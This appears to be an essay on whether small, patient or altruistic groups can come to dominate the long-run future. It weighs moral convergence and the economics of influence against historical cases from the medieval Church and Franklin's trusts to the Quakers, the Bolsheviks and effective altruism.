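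People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers are still close together after 10 metres, but that is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. Two who walk in straight lines one degree apart will be about 1.7 miles from each other by then.

Past moral progress may not show that better arguments win. Our values come from the same history we are judging, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved in the right direction. Forethought suggests that liberal values might have spread because of who happened to industrialise first or win the major wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries adopted them to make trade and peace easier. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress in a world where machines do all the work.

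Some of the progress also came from people demanding better treatment for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain, whatever anyone does to them.

Even if reflection led to the right answer, people might not want to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after a thousand years of careful thought you would conclude that a stranger needed the money more. You would probably still buy the present. Althaus and his co-authors cite surveys in which 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. They add that a fanatic with very powerful technology might use it to make the world match his beliefs instead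 of changing his mind.

These doubts give more reason to think that people won't agree completely than that their values won't improve. If everyone gave up torture after hearing the arguments against it, the future would be much better even if they still disagreed about everything else. The doubts are more serious if small disagreements can make the future lose most of its value.

### With or without moral facts

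Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, people who reason well could converge on those facts. But Forethought expects that the moral truth would strike most people as strange and would often require them to do things they don't want to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives you some motivation to do it. If it does, people may avoid finding out what is right, much as they avoid people collecting for charity. If it doesn't, they may find out what is right and still not do it, just as many people already believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

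Anti-realists think there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values. On one version, what is right for you is whatever you would want after reflecting in the way you think best. This makes it easier for you to care about doing what is right, but it gives little reason to expect different people to end up agreeing. Even two people who decide that only pleasure and pain matter may disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, or which kinds of minds can have them.

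Suppose there are 50 such questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each one. If agreement on each question is independent of agreement on the others, they have about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on all 50. In reality, people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on others, so the chance would be higher.

Forethought argues against seeking as much power as you can, even if nobody else will want quite what you want. Suppose people's values never converge, and the future is on course to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that to about a millionth. But if people with different starting points do tend to converge, and a future in which humanity survives would be 10% as good as possible, you could achieve as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. Forethought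 thinks a person who devoted her life to this could raise it by more than that.

### What altruists could do with 1%

Christiano's claim about altruists with 1% of resources starts from his weaker claim that altruists should do at least as much good with their resources as anyone else, by their own standards, because they could always copy what others do. But altruists with 1% of resources would produce more than half of all value only if each unit of their resources did more than 99 times as much good as a unit in other people's hands.

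He had reason to expect a large k, because self-interested people might fill the future with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival and never enjoy it. But he acknowledged that some people think productive minds are valuable in themselves, and for them k could be close to 1.

Even if k is very large, the future could still be disappointing. Compared with a future in which altruists control everything, one in which they control 1% is worth

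0.01 + 0.99/k

If k is 1,000, altruists produce about 91% of the value, but the future is worth only 1.1% of what it could have been. Christiano's claim requires k to be larger than 99, and for any such k the future is worth less than 2% of what it could have been. To bring it within his factor of 10, altruists would need at least 9% of all resources, or some very good trades. Christiano expected them to have much more than 1%, so he doesn't contradict himself.

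Self-interest might do better than this suggests. Forethought considers an analogy with wealth. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, but people became richer by trading with each other for their own benefit. Similarly, if having a good experience makes it obvious that the experience is good, people seeking the best for themselves might all discover the most valuable experiences. However, this wouldn't give them any reason to create more people to share those experiences.

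### A narrow target

A future can go well for everyone in it and still fall far short of what was possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as one in which things go exceptionally well. By its definition, a future is less than half as good as an exceptionally good one if you should prefer a 50–50 gamble between the exceptionally good one and early extinction to having the lesser future for certain.

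They describe a future in which a hundred billion people live very happy and free lives, at peace and in an unspoiled natural world. Most of us would be delighted with it. But if value increases in proportion to the number of happy people, and humanity could have filled many galaxies with them, this future achieves only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

The future could also have a serious flaw that the people living in it don't notice. They might own digital minds that deserve rights, or they might give digital minds the vote and lose control of a world that only humans could have made worthwhile. They might believe that only happiness matters when friendship and knowledge matter too, or the reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which of these would be mistakes, but they argue that a single mistake could be enough to lose most of the future's value.

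One model treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are five factors and society scores 80% on each, the future is worth 33% of the best possible. With ten factors it is worth 11%, and if any factor is zero, the future is worth nothing. If the factors were instead added with equal weights, the same society's future would be worth 80%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one kind of value can make up for the lack of another.

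*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, points out that the product model may lead to implausible conclusions. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of a nearly ideal one. Two hundred factors at 80% each would give roughly that result. Improving the future would then matter more than surviving to see it, even if we could hardly improve it. MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% corresponds to eleven to thirteen factors at 80% each, though he didn't arrive at it this way.

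The definition also implies that if the happy world of a hundred billion people is worth less than half of the best future, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to that world. Many people will find this hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse the gamble has a reason to think that the target is wider than Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, and that good but imperfect values would be enough.

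### When well-meaning people are wrong

If the target is narrow, it isn't enough for people with good values to win, because they can aim at what is good overall and still miss. Crawford argues that even if they were the only ones with any influence, we couldn't be confident of a good future. Steering events over very long periods is extremely hard when you don't know what your actions will lead to. They might build powerful AI systems and fail to give them the right values, or give them the values they intended and later realise they no longer believe in those values. They might also end up in a war with aliens.

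Crawford thinks the mistakes fanatics make don't cancel out those of well-meaning people, because there are many ways for the future to go badly and few ways for it to go well. Suppose the two groups are equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 60% chance of getting what it wants. The future is worth 100 if the well-meaning group gets what it wants, −100 if the fanatics do, and −20 if the winner fails. A victory for the well-meaning group is then worth 52 on average and a victory for the fanatics −68, so the expected value of the contest is −8. To bring it up to zero, the well-meaning group would need about a 57% chance of winning.

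## What historical cases show

A historical case supports the claim about influence only if a group ended up with a larger share of resources or decisions than its starting share of people or wealth. How the group grew matters just as much. For example, a church that grew rich from donations is poor evidence that patient investors outgrow impatient ones. Similarly, if a party took power by force, its success is poor evidence that good arguments spread. Whether the group then used its influence well depends on who is judging.

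Famous groups are also a misleading sample. Suppose 1,000 movements start at the same size, and each has an even chance of doubling or halving every generation. After ten generations, the typical movement is no bigger than when it began, but about one will have doubled every time and be roughly a thousand times larger. People are most likely to write books about that movement, even though it had no advantage over the others. Failures are therefore as informative as successes, though most failed movements left little to study.

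### Land that never left the Church

In the early fourth century the Christian Church owned very little land. By 700 it may have owned a third of the cultivable land in western Europe, according to the historian Ian Wood in *Churches, Clergy and Their Endowments in the Early Middle Ages*.

Hicklin, Patzold and colleagues (2025), in *Property*, trace the Church's accumulation of land to a belief and two legal rules. Christians believed that a gift to a church would help them find God's grace. The law let them give as much as they liked, whatever their heirs wanted, and it forbade churches to part with land except in exchange for something of equal value, so in principle the Church's holdings could only grow. If laypeople gave away one acre in every 1,000 each year, a Church that started with nothing would own a third of the land from these gifts alone after about 405 years, which is roughly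 how long it seems to have taken.

The Church's advantage was that it lasted indefinitely and never sold its property. Its donors were thinking far ahead, but many of them were concerned with the fate of their own souls.

All the figures are uncertain. Wood calls his estimate "no more than a guess." Émile Lesne, an earlier historian, thought a third was too high for Gaul as a whole, because so much of it was uncultivated, but plausible for the land in use. David Herlihy argued that the Church reached this share only in the ninth century. For the eleventh century, he counted how often private charters named a church as the owner of neighboring land, and got figures from a fifth in Italy to almost 40% in northern France.

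Rulers noticed that they were losing wealth to the Church. Gregory of Tours, a bishop who wrote around 580, has the Frankish king Chilperic complain that his treasury is poor because his riches have gone to the churches. Kings took some of the land back. Wood suggests in *Entrusting Western Europe to the Church, 400–750* (2013) that the Church lost more in the eighth century than historians often assume. Kings could also make a church give up control of land it still owned by lending it to a layman, who owed the king military service and paid the church a fifth of the income. In 1059 a council under Pope Nicholas II threatened to excommunicate anyone who kept church property unlawfully.

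Church lawyers said the Church's wealth existed to support the weak, and they called anyone who gave it away a "murderer of the poor." Yet in 906 the abbot Regino of Prüm expected every local church to own at least one farmstead and four enslaved people to work it. In England after the Black Death, when a shortage of workers helped tenants win better terms, church landlords seem to have given way less readily than others. Durham priory was still drawing up lists of its serfs well into the fifteenth century. If serfdom was wrong, then not all of the Church's growth was a gain for good values.

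### The dead hand and the king

English kings tried to stop land from passing into mortmain, or "dead hand", meaning land held by a body that never dies. A lord could collect a payment when a tenant died and his heir took over, but not from an abbey, which had no heirs. Edward I's statute of 1279 forbade transfers to such bodies. According to Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain*, the law was meant to keep land from "the hands of immortal institutions", where the state could neither control nor tax it.

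The law slowed the Church's acquisition of land but did not stop it. The Crown soon began selling licences for transfers, and monks evaded the rules. Thorney Abbey did so scores of times before 1348. Historians question whether the Church was still gaining land at a threatening rate by the time Edward acted.

Henry VIII went much further. He made himself head of the Church in 1534, had officials survey its income in 1535, and got Parliament to transfer every monastery in England to the Crown between 1536 and 1540. England and Wales had had about 825 monasteries. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) states that the monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together had owned about a third of all land. Elsewhere it gives a third as the figure for the monasteries alone, which would leave nothing for the rest of the Church.

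English monks might have foreseen the dissolution of their monasteries. Earlier kings had closed priories that belonged to French houses, Cardinal Wolsey had dissolved some twenty monasteries to pay for an Oxford college and a school in Ipswich, and Swedish, German and Swiss rulers had recently seized monasteries in their own lands. The monks could still do little to prevent the closures. Spreading their land among hundreds of separate houses protected them against a bad abbot or a fire, but not against a king who could close every house at once.

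The Crown quickly sold most of the land. Heldring and colleagues find that parishes where monasteries had owned property later had more gentry and more agricultural patents. In 1831, the share of men working in industry was also about 1.6 percentage points higher in these parishes. They think this is because the land could now be bought and sold and few of its tenants had permanently fixed rents. Some economic historians do not find a lasting effect. If Heldring and colleagues are right, the monasteries shaped England's future partly through what other people did with their land, a kind of influence their founders had never wanted.

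### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin came much closer to testing the theory of patient saving. In his *Codicil to his Will*, written in 1789, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. After a hundred years each fund would have £131,000, and the city would spend £100,000 on public works. The other £31,000 would grow for another century to £4,061,000, which city and state would share. According to the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993), Franklin took the idea from a French mathematician who had mocked American optimism by inventing a man whose legacy gathers interest for 500 years.

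Franklin's arithmetic was right, but he admitted it might be "a vain fancy" to expect his plan to run so long without interruption. DeLeon puts £1,000 at $4,444, so Franklin's forecast for the first century was about $580,000. Mental Floss' *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia a Fortune* reports that in 1887 Boston had about $328,000 and Philadelphia only $70,800. These totals imply returns of roughly 4.5% and 2.9% a year. That gap of about 1.6 points made Boston's fund more than four times as large as Philadelphia's.

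The final totals were further from the forecast. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the two funds' combined value in 1991 at $6.5 million, compared with a forecast of $36 million.

Even so, Boston's share had grown about a thousandfold by 1990, to around $4.5 million, and had also paid for a trade school (Woltman, 1990, *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*). But its influence had shrunk relative to everyone else's. By standard estimates, the output of the United States grew more than 30,000-fold, from about $190 million in 1790 to about $6 trillion in 1990. The Boston fund would have needed about $140 million to keep pace. If it had earned exactly 5% and never spent anything, it would have had only $77 million. A saver earning 5% fell behind because the country had gained so much land and so many people.

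Boston's fund grew faster but did less of what Franklin wanted. Yenawine told DeLeon that Boston had tried to minimise risk and maximise proceeds. The city put most of its money into what he called "a savings company for the rich." Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, which he thought was closer to Franklin's intention, though in the last fifty years most borrowers were buying homes. Neither city kept up the continuous lending to young tradesmen that the will required.

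Some of this was hard to avoid, because apprenticeships were dying out. By 1884 only three people were using Boston's money to start out in a trade, and the trustees dropped the apprenticeship rule. Between 1960 and 1990 the fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students. Franklin, who was born in 1706, might have been delighted, but other people had to decide what he would have wanted for these students.

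People also fought over the money. Bostonians argued from 1890 to 1904 about how to spend the city's first payout, and critics accused a group of aldermen of using some of it for pleasure trips. In 1990 Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending $2.25 million on a party with Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin, apparently because their names combine to make "Ben Franklin". The last of Boston's money went to the trade school in 1994, after several years in court.

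Inspired by Franklin, the millionaire Jonathan Holdeen set up trusts from 1936 that were meant to grow for up to 1,000 years. According to Mental Floss, his gift to Pennsylvania alone would have reached $424 trillion. The courts made the trusts pay out their income every year instead. Judges and kings have been unwilling to let a dead person's property grow without limit, so a patient fund may face the most resistance when its plan looks likely to succeed.

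### A foundation without instructions

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its later size owed more to tax law than to saving. The top rate of estate tax had reached 70% in 1935, and the Fords gave the foundation almost 90% of their company's stock, as Financial History (2017) explains. After both men died in the 1940s, the foundation became the world's largest philanthropy.

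The Ford Foundation's charter said only that the money was for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare." Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, appointed a committee to work out what that should mean, and in 1949 the trustees adopted its plan to reduce poverty and promote peace and democracy worldwide. They also brought in trustees from outside the family. Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes his resignation letter, in which he complained that many professional staff in philanthropy seemed to forget that "the foundation is a creature of capitalism."

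Conservative critics often use the Ford Foundation's story as a warning that foundations can drift from their founders' aims. Capital Research Center reports that McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, at first refused to help the Henry Ford Hospital because hospitals weren't part of the programme. He later gave it $100 million and made clear that there would be no more. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II’s Foundation Resignation*, replies that a foundation can't depart from an intent its founder never stated. He adds that Henry Ford II chose the committee and helped pick the foundation's leaders for decades.

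Fleishman is probably right that nobody broke a promise, but the episode still supports Christiano's worry about value drift. The Ford family's wealth remained influential, but decisions about how to use it passed to people hired from the same professional class as everyone else in philanthropy. In 1973 Henry Ford II said that "we lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board."

John M. Olin, an industrialist with conservative views, took the warning seriously and told his trustees to spend everything within their working lives. His foundation closed in 2005. Spending the money early kept its use close to his aims, but it meant giving up the centuries of growth that patient savers rely on.

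*Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, another of Hanson's essays, suggests that such disappointments are normal. Big, slow projects tend to lose to quick experiments, and people who learn to build fortunes seldom pass their habits on to their grandchildren. Hanson sees religions and ideologies as one fairly clear exception, since they devote resources in the short run to teaching the young, winning converts and keeping them from leaving.

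### Quakers and the slave trade

Britain had perhaps 20,000 Quakers in the 1780s, about 0.2% of its population. They had a larger share of the country's wealth, though it is hard to say how much larger. Quakers couldn't take the oaths that Parliament and the universities required, so many ambitious ones went into business. Quaker families founded Barclays and Lloyds banks and owned large ironworks.

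In 1783, 273 Quakers signed a petition asking Parliament to end the slave trade. Quakers were 0.2% of the population, but four years later they were nine of the twelve founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade, the committee that led the campaign. They supplied money, a printer, and a network of meetings that already connected towns across the country. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire, with £20 million in compensation for the slave owners.

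Most abolitionists were not Quakers. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, nearly twenty times the number of Quakers in the country. William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, was an Anglican.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why the British campaign against the slave trade began when it did. Many British people already disliked slavery but had done nothing about it. He argues that the American Revolution changed this by starting a quarrel about which side really stood for liberty, which made opposing the slave trade a way to gain moral standing. Quaker reformers had their own reasons, since the campaign helped to renew their society and give it a public purpose. If Brown is right, the movement depended on an unusual political moment and might never have happened.

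Some historians give more weight to other causes. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable and growing when Parliament ended it. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, above all in Saint-Domingue from 1791 and in Jamaica in 1831. In 1806, abolitionists got Parliament to vote to stop much of the slave trade by presenting the measure as a way to hurt France.

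Even if Quakers deserve only a tenth of the credit, that is fifty times their share of the population. But credit doesn't divide neatly when a result needed several causes at once.

A better check is whether the same people achieved their other goals. Quakers opposed all war at least as firmly as they opposed the slave trade, and they had the same money and meetings to draw on. Yet Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. The Quakers' organisation multiplied their influence on the slave trade, which millions of others were ready to oppose, but did very little for their opposition to all war, where they stood alone.

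Quakers took a long time to reach the opposition to slavery that they became famous for. William Penn and many other early Quakers owned slaves, and the Philadelphia meeting did not require its members to free theirs until 1776, after decades of argument by members such as John Woolman and Anthony Benezet. If Quakers had been able to lock in their values in 1700, those values would have included acceptance of slaveholding.

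The Quakers had their greatest political success while their numbers were falling. Britain had probably had at least twice as many Quakers in 1680, and the society kept expelling members who married outsiders.

### Forty per cent a decade

Early Christianity grew from a small group to include much of the Roman Empire. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year. At that rate, there would have been 6.3 million Christians in 300, about a tenth of the empire's 60 million people, and 33.9 million in 350, more than half. Stark thought the rate was believable partly because the Mormons had grown by about 43% a decade for a century.

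In his explanation, people became Christians because their friends and relatives had, and the religion could grow without miracles or mass conversions. Christians nursed the sick during epidemics, so more of them survived and more of their neighbours felt grateful. They also refused to abandon unwanted babies, so they had larger families.

Stark's rate is an assumption chosen to fit the starting and ending numbers of Christians, and nobody in the first century counted them. A small error in the rate compounds over centuries. At 30% a decade, there would have been only about 900,000 Christians in 300, a seventh as many as at 40%. Growth must also have slowed as fewer pagans remained to convert. If we apply the 40% to the ratio of Christians to everyone else, as the replicator equation does, Christians make up about 36% of the empire in 350 instead of 56%.

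Keith Hopkins, in "Christian Number and Its Implications" (1998), found a steady growth curve useful for thinking about early Christianity but stressed how little ancient evidence supports any number on it. Bart Ehrman, in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), thinks growth was much faster than 40% a decade at first and slower later. Most of the evidence about Christian nursing comes from bishops praising fellow Christians.

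Christianity also spread through political power. The emperor Constantine took up the religion around 312 and gave it money and privileges, and in 380 Theodosius made one version of it the official religion. Ramsay MacMullen's *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984) emphasises that later conversions owed much to rewards and force. If Stark is roughly right, Christians grew from almost nobody to about a tenth of the empire in 260 years through conviction, and political power then brought in most of the rest.

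Christians who had asked pagans for toleration didn't always extend it to others. In the 380s, about seventy years after Constantine's conversion, an emperor executed the bishop Priscillian, whom fellow bishops had accused of heresy. The church also ran hospitals and fed the poor.

### Two ways to grow a sect

Ann Lee brought eight followers from England to America in 1774. Her sect, the Shakers, held property in common, treated men and women as equals, and gave up sex. They could grow only by converting adults and taking in orphans, but they still grew by about 9% a year for seventy years, reaching around 5,000 members by the middle of the nineteenth century. Then converts stopped coming, and many of the orphans left when they grew up. By 2017 only two Shakers remained, in a village in Maine.

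The Amish, a Protestant group who avoid much modern technology, win almost no converts, but their US population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, or about 3.5% a year. A typical couple has six or more children, and roughly 85% of those children remain Amish. Over the same period, the Amish share of the American population rose from 0.007% to 0.12%. If it kept rising at the same pace, they would be half the population in about 290 years.

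Amish growth will probably slow, because farmland is scarce and families may shrink as Amish men take factory jobs. But comparing the Amish with the Shakers supports the view that children add to a group's numbers only if they stay in it. It also suggests that early growth doesn't reliably predict survival. Someone in 1845 who extrapolated the Shakers' growth rate would have expected them to outnumber all other Americans within about 150 years.

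The Amish have grown in number without gaining much control. They usually leave school at 14, seldom hold public office and often don't vote. They have large families because of their faith and way of life, and few of them are trying to influence how the country is run. Measuring their influence by their population would greatly overstate it.

### A party that took a state

The Bolsheviks, a faction of Russian Marxists led by Lenin, gained more power in less time than any of these groups. Early in 1917 they had at most about 24,000 members, or 0.015% of the Russian Empire's roughly 160 million people. By October they had at least 200,000. This eightfold growth took eight months, compared with the roughly six decades Christians would have needed at Stark's rate.

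Only about one person in 800 in Russia was a Bolshevik when the party seized the capital. Weeks later the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the votes in a national election, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had strong peasant support. When the new assembly met in January 1918, the Bolsheviks closed it after one day. They then won a civil war and ruled about a sixth of the world's land until 1991.

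Historians disagree about why the Bolsheviks won. Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), describes a coup by a ruthless minority. Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), argues that the party was fairly open and listened to workers and soldiers, who wanted peace, land and power for their local councils. Both accounts depend on the war, which had bankrupted the state and left the government without reliable troops. Russia was in a severe crisis, and fanatics grew fastest during crises in Crawford's model.

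Lenin wanted a society without classes or exploitation, which many people would call a good ideal. But he was certain of it and ready to override anyone who disagreed, so he fits the definition of a fanatic used here. Millions died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and the police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. The founders didn't keep their influence for long. The party chose seven men in October 1917 to direct the uprising, and Stalin later had five of them killed. The other two were Stalin himself and Lenin, who had already died.

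Most violent conspiracies by small groups fail. An earlier Russian group, the People's Will, assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and the police destroyed it within a few years. But the few conspiracies that succeed can gain almost total power without having saved resources for centuries.

### Effective altruism

The effective altruism movement is the closest modern test of the claim, since its members are deliberate altruists and many of them care about the far future. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the causes the movement favours, or about 0.01% of the world's wealth. The movement had fewer than 10,000 active members, or about 0.0001% of humanity, so its share of wealth was around a hundred times its share of people.

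Most of the money in effective altruism belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz had made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook before he took an interest in the movement. Patience had little to do with the movement's growth, which looks much less impressive when measured against the wealth its supporters already had when they joined.

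Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, is a different case because he set out to get rich to give the money away. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said he would, with a caveat about what doubling means. After ten rounds of this bet, the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%. The woman in the Kelly example makes the same choice when she stakes everything each time.

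Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at about $26 billion. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. A willingness to risk everything explains only part of this. The customers had never agreed to bet their money, and a risk-neutral person who kept his promises could have lost only his own.

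Many people shared the loss when FTX failed in 2022. Its charitable fund had committed about $160 million that year, and the fund's staff resigned during the collapse. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the effective altruism movement's main organisations, later agreed to pay back about $27 million. The movement's other large source of money also shrank in 2022, because the share price of Facebook's parent company fell by almost two-thirds. Thousands of careful donors with ordinary jobs could do little to offset these losses.

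Some of the movement's money had meanwhile gone into AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a donor who worries about the risks of AI, led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold that stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024, and the profit went to creditors.

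Anthropic's links with effective altruism are disputed. Daniela Amodei, its president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. But her brother Dario, the chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. If the founders keep their pledge, they may give away far more than the movement lost with FTX, though not necessarily to the movement's causes.

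Positions of power have proved less secure than they looked. Two of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The four had enough votes to remove him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board. In 2024, Paul Christiano joined the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

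Defenders of effective altruism point mainly to global health. The blogger Scott Alexander's "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism" (2023) credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, chiefly by paying for things like malaria nets. The philosopher Leif Wenar's "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (2024) replies that such estimates ignore the harm that aid can do and give donors too much credit. Even if Alexander's figure is several times too high, the benefit is unusually large for such a small movement, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the far future.

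The effect on AI is much harder to judge. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Critics, including some within the movement, answer that the movement's money and talent helped start two of the leading companies and so sped up the race it feared. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the values themselves, and argue that dreams of a vast future draw attention away from people AI harms now. Whichever side is right about the race, a tiny group of well-meaning altruists had an enormous influence. The two sides disagree about whether that influence did good or made things worse.

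### The cases compared

| Case | Starting share | Peak influence | Mechanism | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Church | Very little land around 300 | Perhaps a third of cultivable land | Gifts and a ban on selling | Rulers took land back, in England mostly in 1536–40 |
| Franklin's Boston fund | 0.002% of US output | Never much above its start | Compound interest | Paid out by 1994, with its share of output down about thirtyfold |
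| Ford Foundation | $25,000 in 1936 | World's largest philanthropy | Bequests that avoided tax | Family gave up control; still active |
| Quakers | 0.2% of Britons | 9 of 12 founders of the abolition society | Conviction and organisation | Won on slavery, lost on war, shrank |
| Early Christians | 0.002% of the empire, on Stark's assumption | Official religion from 380 | Conversion, then state power | Outlived the empire |
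| Shakers | 9 immigrants | About 5,000 people | Conversion and adoption | Two members by 2017 |
| Amish | 0.007% of Americans in 1900 | 0.12% in 2024, with little political power | Large families who keep their children | Still growing |
| Bolsheviks | 0.015% of the Russian Empire | Control of the Soviet state | Crisis and armed force | State collapsed in 1991 |
| Effective altruism | About 0.0001% of humanity | 0.01% of world wealth in 2021, and early stakes in AI companies | Recruiting rich donors | Lost FTX's money in 2022; still active |
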